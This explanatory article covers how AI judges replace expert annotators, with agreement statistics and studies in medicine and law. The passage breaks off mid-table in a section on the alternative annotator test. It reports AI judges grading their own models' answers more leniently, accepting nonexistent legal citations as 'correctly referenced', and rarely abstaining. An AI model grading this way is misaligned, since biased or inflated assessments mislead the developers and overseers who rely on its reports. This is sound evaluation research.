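# What Expert Annotators Know, and What AI Judges Reproduce or Lose

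## What expert labels are and how AI judges replace them

Expert annotators are trained professionals whom AI developers pay to rate, compare or correct language model output in their own field. For example, a physician picks the better of two answers to a patient's question, a lawyer marks a draft against a list of criteria, and a software engineer reviews a model's proposed change to a program. Developers use the resulting records, called labels, to train and evaluate their models. Supplying this work has become a large business. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

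*Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours. Developers therefore increasingly use AI judges, which are language models prompted or trained to rate or compare outputs in place of a person. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* tested five ways of automating the grading on four expert-graded benchmarks. The simplest method, which gives the model a single list of criteria, in several cases matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the time and money. Whether a judge can replace a physician depends on what the physician puts into a label and how much of that the judge reproduces.

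### From an answer to a label

Suppose a patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is long and friendly. It gives the usual dose, advises taking the drug with food and warns about stomach upset. Answer B is shorter. It warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can harm the kidneys when taken with some blood-pressure tablets, and it suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol instead. A physician reads both and prefers B.

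The physician can record that judgment in several forms. A preference label records only which of the two outputs the rater judged better. Some interfaces also let the rater record how much better, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers have often reduced these ratings to a binary signal before using them, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training. The preferred answer can also be wrong, because it only has to be better than the alternative. If A and B were both dangerous but B slightly less so, the label would still favor B.

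A score places one answer on an absolute scale, say from 1 to 5. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that the rater uses to mark an output. For example, it might give five points for warning about the kidneys, two for stating the maximum daily dose, and minus five for recommending a drug that interacts with the tablets. Someone has to write the rubric beforehand, and in a specialist field that also takes an expert. The physician may also write a reason, from a phrase to a paragraph long.

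The form of a label affects how much of an expert's judgement it captures. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers and gave them 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. A language model wrote documents for each task at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored documents with an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others. In the pairwise comparisons, they chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked that document higher in only 54.2% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Rubric scoring also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes against 1.9 for pairwise comparison. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric criteria, the two documents earned the same points.

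The supplied rubrics may have fitted poorly with the differences that Yang and colleagues had built in, so rubrics are not necessarily worse than preferences. Unlike a preference, a rubric mark also records which criterion the document failed.

### Where the label goes, and what a judge does there

Preference labels commonly go into a reward model. This is a language model that developers have altered so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for a question and an answer. In the standard version that Lambert describes, the rewards r_A and r_B determine the probability that a rater prefers B:

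P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the model currently gives B a reward of 2 and A a reward of 1, the formula yields 0.73. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, −log P, which makes the physician's actual choice more probable. The penalty here is 0.31. If the rewards were reversed, it would be 1.31 and the correction would be larger. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so it leaves out the physician's written reason. Once the reward model has learned from many such pairs, developers train the chatbot to produce answers that receive high rewards.

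Developers more often use scores and rubric marks for evaluation, averaging them to see whether a new model is better than the last one, though some also train on rubric marks directly. Developers can also use expert labels to test the AI judge itself. They run the judge on outputs that experts have already labelled and count the matches. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends calibrating judges against human experts in this way, and doing so frequently where quality is subjective.

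An AI judge can take the expert's place at any of these points. As *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes the set-up in medicine, the judge receives the original question, the candidate answer, and either a rubric or a reference answer (a model solution for comparison). It returns a structured assessment of correctness, completeness or whatever else the developer specified. In a pairwise set-up, it receives A and B together and returns a choice. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies of such judges. In 42 of them, the judge mainly scored single outputs. The judge was used only for evaluation in 37 studies, its scores guided the training of another model in three, and it was one component of a multi-model system in nine.

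How much expert knowledge the judge must supply depends heavily on what it is given. If a physician has written "warns about the kidneys" into the rubric, the judge only has to find that warning in answer B. If the rubric just says "is the answer safe and complete?", the judge has to identify the kidney risk without help. Both are called AI judging, but a good result with the first kind of rubric is weak evidence about the second.

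Software tests can also grade a program by running it. Tests and AI judges are both automated graders, meaning they score work without a person. Anthropic describes an example task in which a model must fix a login flaw. Tests check that the fixed program rejects an empty password and a null value (no password at all), while an AI judge uses a rubric to assess the quality of the code.

### Three kinds of expert knowledge

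*Tacit judgment* is skilled discrimination that experts cannot fully state as rules. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) writes, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example is a cyclist, who attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small muscular acts that he cannot list. Polanyi thinks diagnosis works similarly. Medical students can learn the symptoms of each disease from textbooks, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside by practising under a teacher. He grants that analysis can identify some of the hidden particulars, much as a motion study breaks down an athlete's movement, but a learner who has mastered every fragment must still discover how to put them together.

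A rubric is like a motion study of expert judgment, so on Polanyi's view it should help but leave something out. His argument does not rule out a machine acquiring the skill, since students learn it from cases and a model might too.

In medicine, tacit judgment could be a physician's sense that answer A, though accurate line by line, fits a healthy thirty-year-old but not this patient. In law, Yang and colleagues point to persuasive force and strategic judgment, which experienced attorneys may find easier to recognise than to list. A programmer may see that a patch works but will be very hard to maintain, and struggle to explain why that was obvious.

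*Knowing what is missing* is the ability to notice an omission, the error of leaving out something that should be there. A reader can check a commission, the error of adding or altering something so that it is wrong, because it is on the page. To catch an omission, the reader must already have an idea of what a full answer contains. In the medical example, Answer A doesn't mention the kidneys. For law, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a data vendor's benchmark of tax work, describes a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly found that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. In code, an engineer would notice that a repaired login rejects an empty password but doesn't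 handle a null value.

*Domain norms* are the standards of acceptable work that a profession or project shares, written or unwritten. A physician may expect advice about a medicine to end with the symptoms that should send the patient to a doctor. Yang and colleagues used two rounds of comments from an attorney with more than 30 years' experience to make the formatting of their test documents match what senior lawyers expect. The maintainers of a software project may refuse any repair that arrives without a new test, even if it works well. Unlike tacit judgment, these norms are often easy to state when someone asks, but they vary between workplaces, and an outsider may not know to ask. The three kinds of knowledge overlap, and a physician's alarm at the missing kidney warning can draw on all of them at once.

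### How a label loses the knowledge behind it

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. The physician may have preferred B because A did not mention the kidneys, because B follows the convention of sending patients to a pharmacist, or because B seemed to suit this patient better overall. The dataset records only "B" in each case. An AI judge that favours whichever answer sounds more cautious will also return "B" and get full credit.

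JudgmentBench provides evidence about one such shortcut, choosing the longer document. Its documents of higher intended quality were also longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which document in a pair was longer and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better document, assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. This does not prove that the lawyers were careless, because length may be part of legal quality, since careful work covers more edge cases. Still, a judge that knew no law and always picked the longer document would probably have agreed with the lawyers more often than chance.

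Large numbers of labels can correct some of this. A rule such as "longer is better" fails when the longer answer is worse, and the rule will be exposed if the dataset contains enough such pairs. But if few pairs were decided by an omission, a judge can score well while missing every omission.

Written reasons record more than a one-bit label does, but they also leave out some of the expert's thinking. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers, as they describe in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. Eighteen experts typed consultation replies to a simulated instructor as examples for the model. Experts later reported that these short replies did not fully express the reasoning behind their advice.

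### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on an AI judge is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong judges in early work agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time, but that agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise. A judge can also give consistent scores without agreeing with humans. The same paper cites two small judges that gave nearly the same scores on every run but correlated only weakly with a human panel.

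Experts also disagree with one another, so researchers usually compare a judge's rate of agreement with experts to the rate at which experts agree with each other. In JudgmentBench, an individual lawyer's preference matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, although they were generally reading different versions of the documents. By that standard, a judge that matches lawyers two times in three does about as well as another lawyer would. High agreement among experts doesn't guarantee quality, since they may all be responding to the same surface feature.

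Raw agreement also flatters raters when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose a physician and an AI judge each sort 100 answers, and each calls 90 safe and 10 unsafe. If they sorted independently, they would both say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 88 answers, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.88. They agree on only four of the ten answers that the physician called unsafe.

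A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *LexRubric* (2026) compared an AI judge with three legal experts on individual rubric items and reports average raw agreement of 79.36% and an average kappa of 0.589, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't show whether the judge reached the same label as the expert for the same reasons.

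Researchers have therefore used several other designs alongside agreement rates, each suited to a different question.

| Design | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rates | Have experts and a judge label the same outputs and count the matches | How often does the judge return the expert's label? |
| Comparison with professional decisions | Set automated grades beside decisions from ordinary professional work, such as an examiner's mark or a maintainer's verdict on a patch | Does a good grade mean that the profession would accept the work? |
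| Written reasons | Collect experts' explanations for their choices and compare them with a judge's | Do expert and judge agree on the same grounds? |
| Planted omissions | Delete a known item from a complete text and have a judge assess what remains | Does the judge detect a gap when little else has changed? |
| Transfer of expert knowledge | Give a judge expert rubrics, reference answers, examples or training, and measure the change | How much can experts hand over, and in what form? |
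| Reviews of validation | Survey how published studies tested their judges | Would the usual checks have revealed a loss? |

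## Medicine: how often AI judges agree with physicians

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and was built with contributions from 262 physicians. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply might earn seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,474 of the questions to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The rubrics for those questions held 41,180 criteria, or about 12 per question.

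An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians mark replies as well. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 of these physician marks, made by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. A case is one reply checked against one criterion.

OpenAI measured agreement with a statistic called macro F1. An F1 score looks at one label, such as "met", and combines two rates. Precision is the share of the judge's "met" marks that the physician also gave, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" marks that the judge also gave. The formula is

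F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of their marks. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random 3,000 of the physician-marked examples and got 0.707. Physicians compared with one another scored 0.681. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would.

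### What the HealthBench check tests

Physicians wrote the danger of a double dose of warfarin into the rubric before GPT-4.1 started marking, as they did with the kidney warning in the ibuprofen example. The check therefore tests how well GPT-4.1 applies knowledge the physicians supplied, and doesn't test whether it has that knowledge itself.

In Agnoli and colleagues' own study, the physicians' rubrics and GPT-4.1 allowed coders with no clinical expertise to grade thousands of medical answers. Google's AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. GPT-4.1 could detect these gaps because physicians had listed what the answers should include.

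The physicians also marked only 34 general criteria, which HealthBench calls consensus criteria and applies across many conversations. They did not mark the thousands of criteria written for a single conversation, like the one about warfarin. Those may well be easier to mark, since it is usually clear whether a reply recommends a double dose, while the general ones can require some judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of the consensus criteria. By majority vote, about 70% of it was normative, meaning that it called for a view of what is appropriate and not just a check of fact or procedure, though the models agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.43). So GPT-4.1 does more than look things up when it marks these criteria, but it works from criteria that physicians wrote.

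### The spread across studies

In other medical studies, agreement ranges from mediocre to nearly perfect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that appeared between January 2023 and February 2026, compared with 49 in the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues. Raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies. Another 13 results were correlations, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94. Correlations show whether a judge ranks answers in the same order as experts, even if its scores are higher or lower overall.

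Much of the spread seems to come from differences between tasks. The 0.96 comes from a group of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. In another study, a judge checked 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records and agreed with clinicians on 89% of them. Agreement was 0.73 for mental-health counselling, where the rubric used more subjective language. The lowest figure, 0.66, comes from a task in which GPT-5.2 judged whether a link between two biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong. That task is tightly defined but requires fine distinctions, so a clear format does not guarantee high agreement.

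These comparisons are suggestive at best because the studies used different judges, rubrics and experts, so Li and colleagues decline to combine them into a single estimate. They know of no large study that varied the judge's setup while keeping the clinical task fixed.

An AI judge's measured agreement with experts can depend as much on how agreement is defined as on which judge is used. In one study of medical summaries, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. The first test is much easier to pass. If two of three physicians call a summary safe and the third calls it unsafe, the judge will agree with at least one of them whichever answer it gives, so every such split counts as a success. Which figure a reader sees could therefore affect whether they trust the judge enough to use it.

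High agreement may also fail to carry over to slightly different material. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had altered. This is one judge on one task, but the drop is large, and the score on the original concepts did not predict it. The 0.24 is also well below the range of 0.59 to 0.88 that Li and colleagues give for kappa across studies, so the pooled range describes judges under fairly favourable conditions.

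Some of the reviewed studies describe the judges' errors. In a study of diagnosis coding, where software assigns standard codes to a patient's conditions, judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled conditions from the patient's past, so they overestimated how well the coding models performed. A clinician would know from how a note is written whether "heart failure" is today's problem or part of the history. In a study of clinical summaries, judges were poor at detecting invented facts, and on some criteria they tracked expert ratings less closely than BERTScore, an older automatic measure of how similar two texts are.

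### Guidance, empathy and safety

An overall agreement rate can hide that a judge is good on one criterion and poor on another. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) looked at each criterion separately, using a dataset called MentalAlign-70k. They took 1,000 messages from people seeking mental-health support, each with one human reply and nine from chatbots. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing who or what had written them. Four AI judges rated the same replies.

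The researchers then calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation, a measure of how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the things being rated. The version for consistency depends on whether judge and experts rank the chatbots alike. The version for absolute agreement also falls if the judge is systematically more generous or more severe:

consistency = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E)

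absolute agreement = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + k(J − E)/n)

Here k is the number of raters and n is the number of chatbots. R measures how much the chatbots' average scores differ, J measures how much the raters' overall averages differ, and E measures the remaining scatter. Suppose experts give three chatbots average scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the chatbots in the same order but scores each one point higher, so consistency is 1 but absolute agreement is only 0.67.

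The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four judges: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column is the judge's average score minus the experts' average score.

| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge minus experts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
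| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges did best on informativeness and on guidance, which means offering structure and next steps. On empathy they ranked the chatbots much as the experts did, but every judge scored them too high. GPT-4o's average score was 4.78, while the experts' was 3.96. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is warmer, and who might be able to subtract the difference, but it would mislead one who is deciding whether a chatbot is empathetic enough to release. The empathy rankings are also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.33 to 0.89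 for GPT-4o).

The safety result is the most worrying, and Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety may require expertise the AI judges lack. But the narrow range of scores could explain at least part of the low consistency. The experts' average safety scores ran only from 4.46 to 4.96 across the nine chatbots, while their guidance scores ran from 3.07 to 4.51. When all the chatbots score nearly the same, R is small, and a little scatter is enough to change their ranking. Low consistency on safety could therefore mean that the judges cannot recognise unsafe advice, or that these chatbots seldom gave any.

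Badawi and colleagues calculated reliability from each chatbot's average over 1,000 conversations, which removes the noise of individual conversations and leaves nine data points per judge. A judge could miss the one reply in a hundred that would push a suicidal person closer to harm, and the averages would barely change. For the same reason, the high figures for guidance show that a judge can rank chatbots, but they are much weaker evidence that it can assess a particular piece of advice.

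*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes two other studies from 2026 that also point to gaps an overall agreement rate would hide. Shi and colleagues used de-identified patient cases from several centres and found that ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury improved agreement only slightly.

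The jury result is informative because combining judges should help if each makes its own random mistakes, but voting does not remove mistakes they share. Shi and colleagues' result is harder to interpret, since a difference between physicians and AI evaluators does not show who was right. Still, it makes it less likely that the gaps elsewhere come only from the quirks of a three-person expert panel. Bokov and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a judge separately on each criterion and should not assume that good agreement on factual completeness extends to treatment or safety.

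### Leaning on the reference answer

Many AI judges in medicine work from a reference answer instead of a rubric. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an answer goes beyond the reference. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions in Polish medical exams, so models had to write an answer. The official exam answer served as the reference. Medical experts and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether each written answer was correct.

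On 743 answers, the kappa between the experts and the AI judge was 0.649. The judge was more lenient, accepting 270 answers while the experts accepted 220. The experts agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.921. The true gap is probably smaller, because the 0.921 comes from only 15 control questions and Lasik and colleagues had first removed one expert whose answers differed from the rest.

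For the study, a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After dropping three cases with outdated reference answers, the physician sorted the other 71 by possible cause of the disagreement. A case could fall into more than one category.

In 14 cases, the answer contained what the reference asked for but added unnecessary, incorrect information. The experts rejected all 14. In each of these cases the expert disagreed with all seven judges, so every judge must have accepted the answer. Another 14 answers used medical terms that do not exist, including hybrids of Polish with English or Latin. The experts rejected 12 of these, often treating an invented term as a sign that the writer was unreliable. The judges usually accepted such terms if the meaning could be guessed.

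The judges could also be too strict. Some questions became ambiguous without their answer options. In 20 cases, the answer was reasonable for the question as worded but did not match the reference. The experts accepted 19 of these answers, which means all seven judges had rejected those 19.

All of this is consistent with a judge that compares the answer with the reference and gives little weight to anything else. Suppose the reference for the ibuprofen question described earlier is "warn about the kidneys". A reply that gives the warning but also recommends a dangerous daily dose could pass. A physician would object to the dose, whether or not the reference mentioned it.

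Lasik and colleagues chose these cases because they were disagreements, so the counts don't measure how often such errors occur. One physician sorted the cases and could see the experts' decisions and comments. The expert whom the researchers had removed for unusual answers accounted for 28 of the 71 cases. Excluding those 28 leaves only seven of the 20 reasonable alternative readings, but all 14 cases with errors in the extra content. The finding that judges overlook errors outside the reference is therefore more robust than the one about alternative readings.

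It is also unclear whether the judges lacked the knowledge or did not use it. GPT-5.5 may be able to recognize that a term is not a real medical word and still accept the answer, because the instructions seem to require only that it match. Lasik and colleagues think that more explicit instructions could remove some of the disagreement. If so, the judges would be missing a domain norm that someone could write down, namely that a medical answer with a serious error anywhere in it is wrong.

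### Knowing when not to judge

Physicians sometimes decline to give a verdict because a question is outside their competence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* tested whether AI judges do the same. Five language models completed 3,800 fill-in-the-blank flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians and nine AI judges then labelled the answers "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The instructions reserved "abstain" for answers the rater lacked the expertise to judge with confidence.

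By the usual measure, the best judge agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as the average physician did. The researchers compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.694 against the consensus of all ten. This comparison is fairer than many because it measures both the judge and the individual physician against a consensus.

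Most of the judges abstained far less often than the physicians. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, labelled 19,000 answers each and never abstained. Five of the other seven abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer. The remaining two, small models that agreed least with the physicians, abstained on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers, but did not clearly abstain more as the questions got harder.

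Abstentions could not affect the kappa, because the researchers excluded them from the calculation. If a physician declined to judge an answer that Gemini 3 Flash confidently labelled, the comparison for that answer left that physician out. The difference matters in practice because a developer who sees an abstention knows to ask someone else, but gets no such signal from a confident wrong label.

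Still, the judges' lower rate of abstention is not necessarily a fault. The physicians were mostly neurologists, and a neurologist may sensibly decline a question about a skin disease that a model trained on all of medicine can answer. The physicians also agreed poorly about which questions were hard. The study did not test whether the judges misjudged the answers on which the physicians abstained, so it does not show how useful those abstentions were.

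The same study found that judges tend to favour their own answers. Five models both wrote and judged answers, and four of them marked their own more leniently than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth marked its own more harshly. A bias of that size could easily change which of two similar models ranks higher, even when the judge's overall agreement with physicians is high.

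### Are physicians' labels mostly noise?

All these comparisons take physicians as the standard, and a sceptic could object that the standard is poor. In HealthBench, two physicians who mark the same case disagree about 22% of the time. Since 77% of all marks are "met", two physicians marking at random in those proportions would agree on about 65% of cases, so agreement of 78% gives a kappa of only about 0.38. If physicians' labels are mostly noise, they contain little expert knowledge for a judge to lose, and a judge that gives steadier answers might even be preferable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of medical tasks in which a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43).

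Borgohain and Mariathas examined where the variation in HealthBench's marks comes from. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted a model in which each mark is the sum of four parts:

mark = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect is positive for lenient physicians and negative for strict ones. The criterion effect is positive for criteria that replies usually meet. The physician effect accounts for 2.4% of the variance in the marks and the criterion effect for 15.8%. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%. Differences in strictness therefore explain little of the disagreement among physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

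Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to physicians judging particular cases differently and to inconsistency within each physician. But their model has no term for the case itself, so the figure also includes variation that isn't noise, which arises because some replies meet a criterion and others do not. Disagreement over the same case makes up roughly 60% of the total variation. With marks of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. The rest of the variation includes real differences between replies that physicians agree on.

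The disagreement also varied partly with the kind of uncertainty in a conversation, which a separate group of physicians had tagged for some conversations. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was badly phrased. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in the second group (0.28/0.72 compared with 0.132/0.868), which is an odds ratio of 2.55. When the only uncertainty was medical, because the evidence does not settle the question, physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases, for an odds ratio of 1.01 relative to cases with no uncertainty.

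This is surprising, since one might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine has no firm answer. Perhaps they agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good reply should say so. But when information is missing, each physician has to assume what it is. If a patient asks about ibuprofen and mentions "blood pressure tablets" without naming them, one physician may assume a type that strains the kidneys and fail a reply that leaves out the warning. Another may assume a safer type and pass the same reply. Both could be using sound clinical judgment about different imagined patients, and their marks would not record what they assumed.

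But missing information explains only a little of the disagreement. The tags account for about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, and medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the length of the reply explain no more. Borgohain and Mariathas also used a numerical representation of the full text to predict which cases physicians would disagree on, but the predictions were no better than chance.

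The noise objection is partly right. Physicians' marks contain a lot of unexplained disagreement, and a judge should not be expected to reproduce all of it. The data don't show how much of that disagreement reflects expertise. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a mark, so when they disagreed there was no majority to suggest who was mistaken. No physician marked the same case twice. If physicians often changed their minds on a second reading, much of the disagreement would be random. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the physicians in HealthBench did repeat their marks, each would be responding to something in the reply that the other had missed or weighed differently.

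The answer would change how to interpret GPT-4.1's score of 0.709. Suppose one physician fails a reply because it overlooks a rare but serious drug interaction, while a second physician and GPT-4.1 both pass it. GPT-4.1 then agrees with one physician and disagrees with the other, just as it would if the first physician had misread the reply.

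## Law: AI judges compared with examiners and lawyers

When two physicians disagreed in HealthBench, nothing in the data showed who was right. Law exams have a firmer standard, because a professor or an official committee has already decided what a good answer contains. Two 2025 studies checked AI judges against that standard and reached opposite conclusions.

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, along with the professors' reference answers. Language models answered the open questions. Three of those models, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, then graded every answer against the professor's, including the answers they had written themselves, and the lowest of the three scores counted. Three legal experts also marked a sample of 50 answers. The combined AI judge came closer to the average mark of any two experts than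 the remaining expert did. Fan and colleagues call the judge a statistically justified replacement for expert marking.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave language models the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and have two hours to draft the judgment. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, each drafted a judgment. The official examining committee and a GPT-4o judge both marked all three. Each cell below shows the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second. Another 20 points, not shown, covered language and the logic and wording of the ruling.

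| Writer of the judgment | Construction (of 20) | Legal provisions (of 30) | Analysis of facts (of 30) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 / 15 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10 / 18 | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik | 1 / 15 | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 8 / 85 |

A pass requires 50 points and no fundamental errors, so all three judgments failed under the committee's grading. GPT-4o scored them 51 to 77 points higher than the committee did, with the largest increase for the worst judgment. Its scores for the best and worst judgments were only five points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

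The written feedback reveals more than the totals. The committee found that Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist, while GPT-4o's feedback described its provisions as "correctly referenced". Bielik's judgment had no signatures and was dated before the appeal it was supposed to decide, while GPT-4o's feedback criticized its section numbering.

The main issue in the case was whether a public buyer should have asked a bidder for missing documents. Under Article 107(2) of the procurement law, it should have. Bielik's answer relied on Article 107(3), which prohibits adding such documents, and the committee concluded that the answer had misidentified the core legal issue. GPT-4o's assessment identified the same error but underrated it, calling it a "minor discrepancy" and deducting two points out of 30.

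Three judgments on one case cannot show how often this happens. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher, although its members denied this. But harshness would not explain why GPT-4o accepted citations of nonexistent articles.

### The alternative annotator test, step by step

The Zurich result rests on the alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025. The idea is that an AI judge can stand in for an expert if it matches the other experts at least as well as that expert does. With three experts and 50 answers, the test works as follows.

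1. Set one expert aside, and average the other two experts' marks for each answer.
2. Compare distances. If the other two gave 6 and 8, their average is 7. A judge that gave 6 is one point away, and an expert who gave 4 is three points away, so the judge wins that answer.
3. Count the wins over all 50 answers. Against the first Zurich expert, the judge won 36 and the expert won 14.
4. Check whether luck could explain the count. Each expert win scores +1 and each judge win −1, which gives an average of (14 − 36) / 50 = −0.44. A t-test puts the probability of an average this low at about 0.001 if the judge and the expert were really equally close. Researchers can give the judge a head start at this step, but Fan and colleagues gave it none.
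5. Repeat the procedure with each of the other experts set aside. The judge won 34–16 and 37–13. Three comparisons offer three chances of a lucky result, so the researchers raise the probabilities to compensate. All three stayed below 0.01.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of experts whom the judge beat by a statistically significant margin. A judge passes at 0.5 or above. This one scored 1.00.

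### Passing without an expert's insight

A judge can win these comparisons without knowing any law. In the invented marks below, the judge gives every answer 5 out of 10.

| Answer | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

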